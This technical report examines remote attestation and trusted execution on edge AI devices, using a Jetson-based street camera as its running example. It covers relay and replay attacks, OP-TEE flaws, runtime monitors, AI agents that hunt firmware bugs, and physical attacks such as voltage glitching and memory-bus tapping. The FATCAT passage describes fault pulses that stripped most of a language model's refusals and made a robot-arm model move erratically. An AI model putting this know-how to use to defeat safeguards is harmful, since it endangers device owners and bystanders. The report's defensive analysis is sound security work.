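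Revoking a batch key also affects honest owners, because every phone with that key then fails the check. XDA Developers' *Google's Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* notes that owners couldn't fix this themselves and needed a repair by the manufacturer. Sharing a key among more phones protects privacy better but makes a leak more damaging.

Google (2022) addressed this with *remote key provisioning*, which was optional in Android 12 and became mandatory in Android 13. The factory reads a public key from each phone and uploads it to Google, instead of installing a private attestation key. According to a copy of Android's design documents kept by OmniROM, the phone later requests short-lived certificates over the internet, and Google's server recognises it by the uploaded key. There is no keybox to steal, and a phone can recover from a compromise by obtaining new certificates.

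Remote provisioning still requires trusting the factory. An employee could upload a laptop's public key among those of real phones, and Google's server would then issue certificates to the laptop. Remote provisioning also can't change the keys in older phones, so servers that accept those phones still depend on revocation.

NVIDIA's design gives each street camera its own endorsement key, so if one camera's key leaks, the operator can reject that camera and keep the rest. A leak of the factory's KDK0 list and database would be closer to a leaked keybox, because it could expose a whole production run. The operator could also follow Google's use of short-lived certificates and make each AK certificate expire after a few days. If a contractor kept a camera offline to avoid revocation, the operator would stop accepting its counts once the certificate expired.

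### An answer from another device

A *relay attack* needs no stolen key. Suppose the contractor owns two of the maker's cameras, and the operator accepts any camera that has the maker's certificate. The contractor leaves one camera untouched in a workshop and puts a modified one on the pole. When the operator sends a nonce, the modified camera forwards it to the workshop and returns the untouched camera's quote. The operator then receives a fresh, genuine quote that describes the camera in the workshop instead of the one on the pole.

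The operator can prevent this version by accepting only the AK enrolled for that pole. Birkholz and colleagues similarly warn that, on a company network, a healthy laptop from the right manufacturer may not belong to the company.

But the contractor could then keep the enrolled camera in the workshop and hang a different device on the pole. To stop this, the operator has to tie the quote to the connection that carries the counts. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Mihalcea, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extension to TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. The extension binds the attestation to the key that authenticates the connection. If only the enrolled camera can use that key, the device on the pole can forward quotes but can't send its own counts over the same connection.

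The protection depends on where the camera keeps the connection key. If the key is in a Linux file, an intruder with root could copy it. If it is in the fTPM, the intruder might still use the fTPM to sign data of their choice. No protocol can stop the contractor from pointing the genuine camera at a screen that plays a recording of quiet traffic.

### Old answers and old measurements

The nonce prevents *replay*, in which an attacker records a valid quote and sends it again later. The nonce has to be unpredictable, because if the verifier used the date, the contractor could collect a month of quotes in advance while the approved software was running, then install different software.

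RFC 9334 describes two alternatives to nonces. The device can sign a timestamp, but many trusted execution environments have no clock and would have to rely on an outside one. Or a server can regularly send all devices and verifiers the same *epoch ID*, a value that marks the current period. The verifier then doesn't have to remember a separate nonce for each of several thousand cameras, but an attacker can replay an answer until the period ends.

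A newly signed quote can contain old measurements. If the camera last restarted ninety days ago, a quote signed this morning contains only the measurements from that start. The operator can tell from an unexpected increase in the restart count that the camera has restarted since the last check, perhaps with different software in between.

### A verifier without reference values

A valid quote lets a verifier confirm the value of PCR0 and that the camera's TPM signed it. Without reference values, the verifier can't tell whether that value comes from the current release, an old release with a known flaw or an image the maker never published.

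Project Veraison says that a verifier has to get this information from authoritative sources, which normally requires a business relationship with them. The operator therefore needs a contract under which the maker supplies new values before each release. If the maker goes out of business or stops responding, the camera can still sign quotes, but nobody can interpret them after the next update.

In one test in the OP-TEE guide, a developer rebuilds the application while Veraison still has the old hash, so Veraison doesn't recognise the program and lowers its verdict to "warning". In another, the developer changes an identifier in the attestation service, and Veraison finds no public key registered under the new one. It then rates all eight aspects negatively and reports that cryptographic validation has failed, although nobody has forged anything. Once the developer registers the new identifier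 and hash, the same device passes.

An operator who sees such failures after every update can calculate the new PCR0 value from the maker's images and read the UEFI registers from a test camera that the contractor has never handled. This is safer than registering whatever values the cameras report as the new reference, which detects later changes but approves any software an attacker installed before the first reading.

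## Whether the secure world stays intact while the device runs

Suppose the street camera starts at nine and an intruder breaks into Linux over the network at ten. At noon the intruder is still on the camera, but the operator's server sends a nonce and gets back a quote with a valid signature, the right nonce and the approved register values.

The quote is accurate, but it is evidence only of *boot integrity*, which means that the device loaded approved software when it started. *Runtime integrity* means that the software now in memory is still the approved software and behaves as its code prescribes. The quote can't establish this because the measurements in it were taken at nine, an hour before the break-in, even though the fTPM signed it at noon.

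The noon quote is still useful because it identifies the OP-TEE and UEFI images, so the operator can look up their known flaws. The operator can also restart the camera just before the check and use the restart count in the quote to confirm it. Restarting removes an intruder's code if it exists only in memory, but if the intruder has changed an unmeasured file, such as the counting program, the code runs again as soon as Linux runs that file.

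### A compromised Linux with unchanged measurements

An intruder who exploits a flaw in a network service gets code into that program's memory and may then take over the kernel. Neither step changes the boot measurements in PCR0 to PCR8.

If the maker has Linux's file measurement (IMA) working with the fTPM, a replaced counting program would show up in PCR10, but a change to the copy already running in memory would not. IMA is also part of the kernel, so an intruder who controls the kernel can stop it from recording anything more. Mao and Chang make this objection to a series of IMA extensions. However, the intruder can't remove entries that IMA made before the takeover, so a tool run from a file during the break-in may leave a trace.

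The secure world can read Linux's memory, so several designs monitor Linux from there. According to Mao and Chang, Samsung's Knox periodically checks the Android kernel from S-EL1, and the research system TZ-IMA moves IMA's measuring and checking into the secure world. Hashing works well for kernel code, which should stay the same, but badly for data that changes constantly and has no single correct value. For example, an intruder could raise the confidence threshold at which the camera counts a pedestrian without changing any code. These monitors also depend on the secure world staying intact.

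### What an attacker gains in the secure world

The damage depends on the level the attacker reaches:

- **A trusted application.** The attacker gets that application's keys and data. In the application that signs the vehicle counts, the attacker can ignore the limits on format and sequence numbers and sign any total.
- **OP-TEE.** The attacker controls every trusted application, including the fTPM, and can copy its keys.
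- **The secure monitor.** The attacker controls the bit that separates the two worlds, and therefore both of them.

If an attacker breaks into Linux, the quote from noon is true but out of date. An attacker who breaks into OP-TEE can sign any register values with any nonce, so the quote may be false.

Repairing OP-TEE leaves a stolen endorsement key usable, because the update doesn't change the fTPM's seeds. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that handles this better, the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE). It mixes a hash of the firmware into the keys it derives, so repaired firmware gets new keys. A thief who has the old keys can't compute the new ones without the secret of an earlier boot stage.

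### Flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Mao and Chang cite studies, including a 2020 survey of TrustZone vulnerabilities by Cerdeira and colleagues, as evidence that attackers can break into both trusted applications and secure-world operating systems. Recent OP-TEE advisories are consistent with this.

The vulnerability most damaging to measured boot was disclosed in July 2025. MITRE's *REE userspace code can panic TAs, leading to fTPM PCR reset* (2025) rates it 7.9 on CVSS, a severity scale from 0 to 10. An attacker who controlled Linux could reset the fTPM's registers without restarting the device, then extend them with any values. On an affected camera, an intruder who broke in while it was running could have the fTPM sign a false boot record without stealing a key. The intruder could also unlock keys sealed to the approved register values. An unexpected rise in the restart count might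 reveal the attack.

The record lists OP-TEE 4.5.0 as affected. The street camera runs 4.6.0, but makers with devices on an older Jetson release should check whether their OP-TEE includes the fix.

For 2026, vuln.today's *Optee Os* lists 16 OP-TEE flaws, five of them high in severity, five medium and six low. Grouped by their main effect, they look like this:

| Effect | Flaws | Severity |
|---|---|---|
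| corrupts memory in the secure world | 5 | 5.5 to 8.7 |
| crashes OP-TEE or a trusted application, or uses up its memory | 5 | 3.3 to 7.5 |
| reveals a private key or encrypted data | 4 | 3.3 to 4.7 |
| makes a security check ineffective | 2 | 3.8 and 5.5 |

The severity scores are a rough guide. One flaw lets a signed trusted application corrupt OP-TEE's own memory. It scores 8.4 on version 4 of the scale at vuln.today, but 6.7 in *CVE-2026-71968* from CERT.hr, Croatia's national security response team.

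A flaw with a low score can also be a problem for a particular product. One flaw, rated 3.8, makes OP-TEE compute a wrong authentication tag when a single AES-GCM encryption operation covers more than 512 megabytes. Few trusted applications handle that much data, but one that decrypts a language model might. Another flaw, rated 4.7, can reveal a full private key of the kind two parties use to agree on a shared secret. Debian's *CVE-2026-45614* classes it as a minor issue for Debian, but it is probably more serious for a maker whose cameras use such a key to receive the vision model's decryption key.

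OP-TEE 4.6.0 is in the affected version range for all 16 flaws. Several require hardware or build options the camera lacks. For example, three of the four that reveal secrets are in drivers for HiSilicon or NXP chips. NVIDIA may also have added fixes without changing the version number, as Debian did when it fixed the private-key flaw in its package of version 4.10.0. The operator therefore has to ask the maker which fixes the image contains.

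NVIDIA's own Jetson software has also had vulnerabilities. stack.watch's *NVIDIA Jetson* lists four security bulletins in 2025. The October bulletin included an authentication flaw in UEFI on Orin. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* says NVIDIA fixed the flaw in release 35.6.3.

The UAE Cyber Security Council lists three Jetson flaws from March 2026, two of high severity and one of medium. The medium one concerns the trusted application that supplies the disk encryption passphrase. This application should stop responding to requests once the disk is unlocked, but the start-up code left it enabled. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24153* (2026) rates this flaw 5.2, partly because the attacker needs physical access. Kaiser rated the later start-up flaw 7.0 and also gained access to this application.

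None of these advisories concerns the secure monitor, but this is only weak evidence that the monitor is secure, since fewer people may have looked for flaws in it.

### How a repair reaches the camera

NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) tells users to install the Jetson update from its package server or download page. That may be enough for a developer's board, but the maker of a camera with burned fuses has to build and sign a new image, calculate new reference values and update each camera. If the flaw is in OP-TEE, NVIDIA first has to take the fix from the OP-TEE project.

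Kaiser reported the start-up flaw to NVIDIA on 20 May 2026, and NVIDIA confirmed it on 17 June. In mid-August NVIDIA wrote that it had a fix and wanted to give its partners time to install it before disclosing the flaw. Kaiser published on 3 September, fifteen weeks after the report. By then NVIDIA had fixed three release lines but had not yet fixed the 38 line, which runs only on Jetson Thor modules.

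Debian's package shows a similar delay. OP-TEE 4.11.0 was available by October 2026, according to Debian's *optee-os*. In late November, Debian's unstable edition still had 4.10.0, with 11 open flaws, and its stable edition had 4.5.0, with 16 that Debian had marked as low priority.

### An old trusted application brings back a repaired flaw

If the maker releases a fix for a flaw in the application that signs the vehicle counts, an intruder with root can reinstall the old version, whose signature is still valid. This brings back the flaw without changing PCR0. Mao and Chang cite a 2017 paper on such downgrades and a 2024 study of Android phones, so the problem is well known.

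OP-TEE's version database should prevent this, but part of it did not work for makers who give their suppliers signing subkeys. If a supplier's subkey leaks, the maker issues one with a higher version number, and OP-TEE should then refuse the old one. According to Debian, OP-TEE from version 3.20.0 until 4.11.0 failed to pass the subkey's version to the database. The database received version 0 every time, so its stored version never increased and revoked subkeys kept working.

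This flaw has a medium score of 5.5, but it could let an attacker with a stolen, revoked subkey get a malicious trusted application accepted. An attacker must also do this to exploit the two memory flaws that vuln.today rates 8.4. CVSS scores each flaw separately, so a manufacturer that postpones fixing the medium ones may leave attackers a way to exploit the serious ones. The only remedy Debian lists is the update to 4.11.0.

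A maker can avoid the database by building important applications into the OP-TEE image, as NVIDIA does with the fTPM. PCR0 then covers them, and so does the rollback counter for boot images if the maker has activated it. However, every change to an application then requires a new OP-TEE image.

### PDRIMA: measuring the secure world again and again

Mao and Chang designed PDRIMA to close the gap between nine o'clock and noon for the secure world. It adds a monitor to OP-TEE that works in four stages:

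1. At start-up, the monitor hashes OP-TEE's code and its pseudo trusted applications.
2. When OP-TEE loads a trusted application, the monitor hashes it segment by segment. It can compare the result with a signed list that gives each application's expected hash and minimum version.
3. While the device runs, the monitor records calls to trusted applications and sensitive system calls, including their parameters and results.
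4. If a call arrives and the last check is older than a set interval, the monitor hashes the code again. If the hash has changed, it blocks the call or raises an alert.

Each result goes into a log and extends one of four software registers, using the same rule as a PCR. A remote party sends a nonce and receives the log and registers with a signature. If the interval were five minutes and an attacker changed a trusted application's code at ten, the first request after that would trigger a check, and the noon report would contain the mismatch. The list of minimum versions would also block last year's signing application. The list is part of the OP-TEE image, so this protection doesn't need the version database.

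PDRIMA slows OP-TEE moderately. On a Raspberry Pi 3B+, it increased initialisation time from 285 to 376 milliseconds, or 32%. Loading a 51-kilobyte trusted application took 63 milliseconds without PDRIMA, 80 with measurement and 88 when the monitor also compared the hash with the list. The experiments measured speed and did not include an attack. The board has no secure memory, so they couldn't have shown much protection from Linux.

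PDRIMA depends on the hardware, secure boot and OP-TEE itself being trustworthy. The monitor runs inside OP-TEE with the same privilege, and the key that signs its reports is in the OP-TEE image. An attacker who takes over OP-TEE can switch off the monitor, rewrite its registers and sign a clean report. Repeated hashing covers only the parts of a program that should never change, so it misses attacks that alter only data. Mao and Chang exclude attacks that exploit the time between a check and the use of the checked code, which would include restoring the original code just before the next check.

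The design is therefore best at detecting outdated or altered trusted applications while OP-TEE itself is uncompromised. To detect a takeover of OP-TEE, the monitor would have to run somewhere OP-TEE can't access, such as a more privileged level or a separate chip.

### MATEE: tying each request to its caller

Some attacks leave the secure world's code unchanged and exploit how it processes requests. Suppose the camera's reporting program and a maintenance program use the same trusted application. The application stores a key for the reporting program and returns a number, called a *handle*, for using the key later. If the maintenance program obtains or guesses that number, it may be able to use the key too, because OP-TEE doesn't identify which Linux program is calling.

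*MATEE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts such attacks into six types. OP-TEE's driver already stops two of them, in which one Linux program takes over another's session or shared memory. It has no defence against the other four, which target global variables, other working memory, handles and stored files.

MATEE uses *pointer authentication*, a feature of newer Arm processors that attaches a short cryptographic tag to a number:

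tag = truncate(F(key, handle, caller))

F is a keyed function in the processor, and "caller" is a random 32-bit number that Linux gives each program when it starts. The tag fits into unused bits of the handle. When a program presents a handle, OP-TEE recomputes the tag with that program's number. The maintenance program has a different number, so the tag doesn't match and MATEE terminates it. Tags in the secure world can have up to 31 bits. At that length, a random guess has about one chance in two billion of matching, and the program can't try again after a wrong guess.

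In tests on a simulator, MATEE stopped all six types. It needed 984 lines of new or changed code, 840 of them in OP-TEE, and passed all 137 of OP-TEE's regression tests. The average slowdown was 2.19% over 66 tests and 1.27% for an image classifier with some or all of its ten layers in the secure world. Liu and colleagues measured these times on a board without pointer authentication and substituted four simple operations for each tag instruction. They expect real hardware to be faster.

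MATEE trusts the hardware, the secure world's software and Linux, whose kernel reports who is calling. An intruder with root, the main attacker in the street camera's case, can therefore report the wrong caller. MATEE is useful earlier, when an attacker has taken over one ordinary program but hasn't yet reached the kernel. It protects stored files only until OP-TEE restarts. After that, any program that knows a file's identifier can open the file, unless the trusted application has its own check.

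### AI agents that search for flaws

PDRIMA and MATEE both depend on OP-TEE having no flaw that gives an attacker full control, so it is important to find such flaws before attackers do. AI agents have become good at finding flaws in similar software. MacDonald and colleagues built Mjolnir, a group of agents that examine the source code of roots of trust. The agents first study the project's security rules, then search each file, challenge one another's findings and try to confirm them with tests. The team ran Mjolnir on Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, which are open-source projects for data centres, Chromebooks and server platforms, but not on OP-TEE.

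The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown and relevant to security. The number of distinct flaws may be smaller, because 37 of the findings come from repeated scans of the same Caliptra firmware and could repeat the same flaw. The definition is also broad enough to include missing protections that matter only in combination with a physical attack, and reviewers often disagreed about what to count.

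In a test on 34 known flaws in Caliptra, Mjolnir's agents missed at least half. They found 10 with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, including all five that had a public advisory. A single agent without Mjolnir's structure found at most 7 with Flash and 12 with Argon. In five scans of the same firmware with Flash, 16 of 25 issues turned up only once, so a clean scan is weak evidence that the code is sound.

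Scanning is cheap enough to repeat. A scan of Caliptra's 12,500 lines of runtime firmware with Gemini 4 Argon cost about $31. Three projects now run Mjolnir on proposed code changes, and it checked more than 800 of them in four months. Scanning is most valuable for boot ROMs and hardware designs, where nobody can repair a flaw after manufacture, so chip designers have good reason to scan repeatedly, with several models, before production.

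Attackers can use the same methods, and Mjolnir's code is public. They can also find flaws by studying the code changes that fixed them. MacDonald and colleagues compiled their 34 known flaws by reviewing 295 public code changes, and 29 of the 34 had no advisory. Someone with a capable model could do the same for OP-TEE and find the flaws that remain in devices running older versions. An operator who follows only the advisories would miss many of these flaws.

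The evidence from a camera that no longer gets updates loses value over time, because more people learn how to break into its software. The camera will still sign the same quote in its tenth year as in its first, and the register values will still match the reference values. The operator can give each approved release an expiry date and reject counts from cameras that still run it after that date. This only works if the contract requires the maker to supply security updates for as long as the cameras stay installed.

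## What an attacker with the device in hand can do

A server in a data centre is kept behind locked doors, and the company that runs it decides who can touch it. But a thief can take a street camera off its pole and keep it permanently. The contractor, whose honesty the signed evidence is meant to check, can also take the camera down, keep it in a workshop for a month and put it back.

*faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) quotes Microsoft's guidance on disk encryption, which distinguishes two kinds of physical attacker. An "opportunistic" attacker avoids destructive methods and sophisticated tools. A "targeted" attacker has plenty of time and is willing to open the case and solder. The contractor is a targeted attacker.

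Many designs do not cover an attacker who has the device in hand. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) ran AI models under OP-TEE on a Jetson AGX Orin, the module in the street camera, and encrypted the models with a key derived from another key in the module's fuses. Their design protects a model from someone with root on Linux, but the paper puts fault injection and other invasive physical attacks out of scope.

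Physical attacks fall into three kinds, according to what they defeat:

- **Fault injection** disturbs the chip for an instant, for example with a drop in voltage or an electromagnetic pulse, so that it skips or miscalculates a step. It can defeat a check, such as the signature check in secure boot.
- **Secret extraction** recovers keys from fuses or other protected storage. It defeats the claim that nobody can read a key from the device.
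- **Memory-bus tapping** reads or changes data on the wires between the processor and its memory chips. It defeats protection that relies on controllers inside the processor, as TrustZone's does.

Attackers often combine them, using a fault to run their own code and then using that code to extract keys.

### Faults that defeat a boot check

Secure boot ends in a yes-or-no decision that the processor has to act on. Even if the signature method is unbreakable, a well-timed fault can make the processor continue as if the signature check had passed, so the attacker doesn't need to forge a signature or find a software bug.

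*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on the Tegra X2, an older NVIDIA chip used in the Jetson TX2 module. The researchers found a hidden loader that NVIDIA uses for testing and disables with fuses before it sells the chip. A single brief voltage drop made the boot ROM treat the loader as enabled. The loader doesn't check signatures, so the researchers could run their own code with the boot processor's highest privileges. They copied the entire boot ROM and the keys held in fuses, and decrypted MB1.

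The attack used cheap, readily available equipment. The first success took about eight hours of automated attempts, but once the settings were right, the attack worked in under ten seconds. An attacker could therefore hide a small circuit in the device that repeats the fault at every start, so that the device runs unapproved software even though its fuses were burned correctly.

NVIDIA reproduced the experiments and confirmed the weakness. It told Bittner and colleagues that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. This should include Orin, but the team tested none of the newer chips. Known countermeasures include making the boot code check important decisions twice and adding circuits that detect sudden voltage changes. The team recommends using both, since neither eliminates the risk.

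Two years later, a similar attack worked on Tesla's Autopilot computer, which runs AI models in cars. Three students in Berlin carried it out with about 600 euros' worth of tools, according to Notebookcheck. Keysight (2024), which sells test equipment, describes the main chip as Tesla's own design, with Arm cores and a security system that controls secure boot. According to the abstract of their talk, published by the Chaos Computer Club, the students could extract arbitrary code and user data, as well as a key unique to that computer, which authenticates it to Tesla's servers. Tesla had not responded publicly when Hackster.io published *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*.

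The abstract also gives a reason for such attacks other than theft. The protection that stops competitors from getting Tesla's code and models also blocks outsiders' access to camera recordings that could help investigate a crash.

### Faults in a model that is already running

A fault can also change an AI model after the device has booted cleanly. In *FATCAT* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues aimed electromagnetic pulses at the memory of two current modules, the Jetson Orin Nano and the Jetson AGX Thor, without touching the boot chain or the files on disk.

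Researchers corrupted the language model Llama 3.2 1B as it loaded on Thor. The intact model refused 98 of 100 harmful requests, and the corrupted one refused between 23 and 35. The damage lasted until the next reload. On the Orin Nano, they applied pulses while the model was answering and tried each request 50 times. The model gave at least one unsafe answer to 97 of the 100 requests.

The team also attacked a model that controls a robot arm. In 17% of 163 start-ups, the model was left corrupted, and a third of the corrupted models planned large, erratic movements. In one recorded episode, the arm lunged towards a hand when a fault occurred during operation. Most of the experiments used laboratory equipment, but the team confirmed that a kit costing less than $1,000 also causes faults on the Orin Nano.

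If an attacker changes only the copy of the model in memory, the device's attestation quote would still look normal and a hash of the model file would still match. Horvath and colleagues suggest periodically hashing the weights in memory and comparing the result with a trusted value. This would catch lasting damage but could miss a fault that affects a single answer.

The contractor would find it hard to use this method to make the camera overlook certain vehicles, because the pulses produce random values. Sabotage is easier, since most of the lasting faults on the robot arm broke the model. If the model is public, an attacker can work out on another computer which part to hit. Otherwise, they would have to experiment on the device, which the team did not try. NVIDIA acknowledged the team's report on 19 October 2026, ten days after receiving it.

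### Reading secrets that should never leave the chip

The street camera's identity depends on a firmware TPM (fTPM). Jacob and colleagues extracted everything from the fTPM in AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors, which runs on a security processor inside the chip. With equipment costing under $200, they used a voltage fault to run their own code on the security processor and obtain a value derived from a secret unique to the chip. They then used this value to decrypt the fTPM's stored data.

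They could then open any key sealed by that fTPM, whatever register values or password its policy required, because an attacker who has the TPM's keys can decrypt a sealed file without using the TPM. The team used this to unlock a disk encrypted with Microsoft's BitLocker. With practice, an attack on a new computer took two to three hours. Repeating the decryption on the same computer took about 15 minutes and needed only a fresh copy of its flash chip's contents.

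The difference between the two AMD generations matters for Jetson's keyslots, which let software use a key without reading it. On Zen 2, the team could read the chip's secret. AMD prevented this in Zen 3, but the attackers' code could still make the hardware compute the next value in the chain, which was enough. Likewise, an attacker who could run code early in Orin's start-up might not need to read KDK0 if they could obtain the values derived from it. None of the studies described here demonstrated this on Orin.

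Jacob and colleagues reported their findings to AMD. They expected a full fix no earlier than the next processor generation, because it would require changes to the hardware or the boot ROM. They noted that Intel had already added fault-detection circuits to the processor that runs its fTPM.

The RP2350 is a microcontroller, a small chip for simple devices, with a version of TrustZone and dedicated defences against faults. To test these defences, its maker, Raspberry Pi, offered $10,000, later $20,000, to anyone who could recover a 128-bit secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory, which serves the same purpose as fuses. Secure boot and a read lock protected the secret, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced* reports four winners, all of whom needed physical access to the chip. *Security through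 Transparency*, by Muench, Cullen and colleagues, describes how they extracted secrets despite the defences.

Raspberry Pi listed the flaws in the chip's documentation and planned to fix some of them in later revisions (heise online's *Raspberry Pi RP2350*). In July 2025 the company opened a second contest, on the encryption code behind the chip's secure boot. Nobody had won after almost six months, so it removed one of the defences to make the task easier (Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026)). The lack of winners is encouraging, but it may also mean that the prize attracted too few experts.

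For Orin, the operator has NVIDIA's general assurance about newer chips. Before relying on it, they could ask the camera's maker for independent lab results on Orin itself.

### Tapping the wires to memory

TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory. On a board without other memory encryption, an attacker who taps the wires to the memory chips can read the endorsement seed as it passes, even if the software has no flaws.

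According to NVIDIA's *Memory Encryption*, Jetson Orin encrypts the secure world's memory, and since release 35.2.1 in January 2023 it has by default encrypted the rest of memory too. Thor has the same default. MB1 turns this on according to a setting in the boot configuration table. PCR0 covers neither MB1 nor that table, so the operator can't tell from PCR0 whether encryption is on and has to rely on the maker.

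The method, AES-XTS, is *deterministic*:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a memory location holds either 0 or 1. An observer who can see its ciphertext and learns once which value means 0 can read that location from then on without the key.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, exploited this property on Intel servers. They built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. An earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. By comparing encrypted values recorded on a machine with Intel's highest trust status, they recovered a key that Intel's attestation system accepts. With that key they could sign false attestation reports for software running without any protection. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation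 as their own.

Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attackers also needed control of the server's operating system. An attacker who owns the machine can meet this requirement. Schneier's post describes a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time required at about 15 minutes.

Battering RAM, another attack on servers, alters memory traffic as well as reading it. The researchers' device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. It behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls. The attacker can then corrupt encrypted data or replace it with an old copy (The Hacker News, 2025). The memory encryption doesn't detect that the copy is old. The attack also defeats the firmware fixes that manufacturers released after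 the same group's earlier work, according to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026).

Intel and AMD both replied that their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks on the memory bus. Intel keeps such attacks out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD announced no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). That position is defensible for a server in a guarded building, but it is much less useful to the operator of a camera whose owner is a possible attacker.

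None of these studies tested a Jetson. The server attacks put a device into a memory slot, whereas a Jetson's memory chips are fixed to the module, so tapping them would probably take more skill. But the Jetson uses the same deterministic encryption method as the servers and, according to Horvath and colleagues, doesn't check the integrity of encrypted memory. Its encryption stops an attacker from simply reading secrets off the wires, but the server results suggest it might not stop a team with time and equipment.

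### One key for the fleet or one key per camera

Suppose the operator has 2,000 cameras, and an attacker holding one needs three hours to extract a key, about as long as the attack on AMD's fTPM takes.

| | One shared key | One key per camera |
|---|---|---|
| cameras an attacker can imitate after one extraction | 2,000 | 1 |
| work needed to imitate all of them | 3 hours | 6,000 hours, with access to every camera |
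| cameras that stop being accepted if the operator revokes the stolen key | 2,000 | 1 |

The attack takes about five seconds of work per camera if the whole fleet shares a key, but three hours per camera if each has its own key, or roughly three years of full-time work for the fleet. Cheaper equipment hardly changes this, because the attacker buys it only once.

All machines on the Secret blockchain network hold the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted one machine's private key and used it to get the master key, which exposed the confidential data of the whole network. Bittner and colleagues found signs of similar key sharing in the Tegra X2, whose boot ROM appears to hold a set of factory keys from which NVIDIA assigns one to each device maker.

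KDK0, the source of the street camera's identity, can differ in every camera, while a whole series usually shares OemK1 and SecureBootKey. A maker that can manage a more complicated production process should also give each camera its own OemK1, so that a break-in to one camera doesn't expose the key blobs of the others.

Separate keys can't protect something that every camera contains. If all 2,000 run the same vision model, a thief can copy it by breaking into any one of them. Separate keys also don't stop a contractor from falsifying the counts from a single junction, since the contractor needs only the key from the camera there and already has that camera.

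### When a separate chip helps

Jacob and colleagues recommend a separate TPM chip for most purposes. As of 2023, they knew of no attack that had extracted the full contents of one. They estimated that an attacker who had extracted an AMD fTPM's data could find a typical four-digit BitLocker PIN in half a second. The same search would take about three and a half days with a separate chip, because the chip would still enforce its limit on password guesses.

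A separate TPM chip is weaker than a firmware TPM (fTPM) in devices that unlock their disks without a password. The chip sends the disk key to the processor over wires on the circuit board, where an attacker can record it more easily than they could break an fTPM. A street camera is such a device, because no one is there to enter a PIN when it restarts after a power cut.

For the camera, the choice depends on which secret matters more. A separate chip better protects the identity key, because that key never has to leave the chip. The fTPM may better protect the key that unlocks the disk or the vision model, unless the maker's software encrypts the traffic to the separate chip. A maker could use the chip for identity and the fTPM for the disk key, but would then have to maintain both.

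### Seals, housings and inspections

The remaining defences make it harder to reach the electronics or easier to notice that someone has. After the Tegra X2 attack, NVIDIA suggested covering sensitive parts with resistant epoxy and fixed metal shielding. Bittner and colleagues replied that an attacker who needs to break only one device could move the chip to a custom board. These coverings can also make repairs harder, which matters for a camera that a contractor services.

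A *tamper-evident* housing shows that someone has opened it. A *tamper-responsive* one reacts, for example by erasing its keys or disabling the device. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a proposal for AI chips in data centres, argues that tamper evidence is enough for verifying what a chip has done, provided that tampering with many devices would be noticed. Guarantees about future use also need a tamper response, because otherwise the owner can break the device open and keep using it without the guarantee. The operator wants to verify counts, so a tamper-evident seal may be enough. A seal also avoids the risk that a jolt or hot weather erases the keys of a working camera.

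A seal is useful only if someone inspects it. Suppose the contractor has opened 20 of the 2,000 cameras, and an inspector checks 100 at random and recognises every broken seal. The inspector has about a 64% chance of finding at least one opened camera. If the contractor has opened only one, the chance is 5%. Random inspection therefore deters large-scale fraud much better than it protects a particular junction, so the operator should always include the cameras whose counts matter most.

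The contractor has good reasons to open the outer case, such as cleaning the lens or replacing a cable, so the maker should put a second seal around the Jetson module, and must do so before the contractor first receives the camera. Jacob and colleagues point out that someone can extract a chip's secret before a computer reaches its user, and the secret never changes. A contractor who extracted the secret before the maker applied the seal could install a camera that passes every later inspection.

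Chuang and colleagues report that some server networks responded to TEE.fail by accepting only machines in known, secure data centres, or only processors on an approved list. The operator can keep a list of approved cameras, but checking a camera's location adds little, because the approved location is the pole, where the contractor is supposed to have access.

If an inspector finds a broken inner seal, the operator should revoke the camera's certificates, treat its counts since the last clean inspection as doubtful, and have the module replaced. Reinstalling the software is not enough, because the attacker may have copied secrets from the fuses, and no update can change those secrets.

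## Running a whole language model in secure memory

An intruder with root access to the street camera's Linux system can copy or change the vision model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, without workshop equipment. Encrypting the model file and sealing the key doesn't prevent this, because the model runs under Linux, which has to decrypt it first. If the model ran in the secure world instead, Linux would pass in a picture or a question and receive an answer, but could not read the weights.

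The difficulty is size. Weights are also called parameters, and the memory they need is easy to calculate:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, has about 3.5 million 32-bit parameters and needs 14 MB. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs 8 GB at 8 bits per parameter, or 4 GB at 4 bits, plus working memory. Wang and colleagues put the total for Meta's Llama-3-8B at 8.4 GB, with 8-bit parameters and a prompt of 512 *tokens*, the word fragments that a language model processes.

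### Five limits behind "small secure memory"

Developers often complain that secure memory is too small for AI models. This complaint stems from five limits, and removing one does not remove the others.

| Limit | Example | What a maker can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| memory reserved at boot | 80 MB by default on Jetson Thor | reserve more, which leaves less for Linux |
| protected regions | eight, each an unbroken block | nothing, because the hardware sets the number |
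| OP-TEE's mapping tables | a 14.9 MiB trusted application does not load | load the model separately from the program |
| threads | one per trusted application | change the secure world's operating system |
| accelerator | only Linux can use it | write a driver for the secure world |

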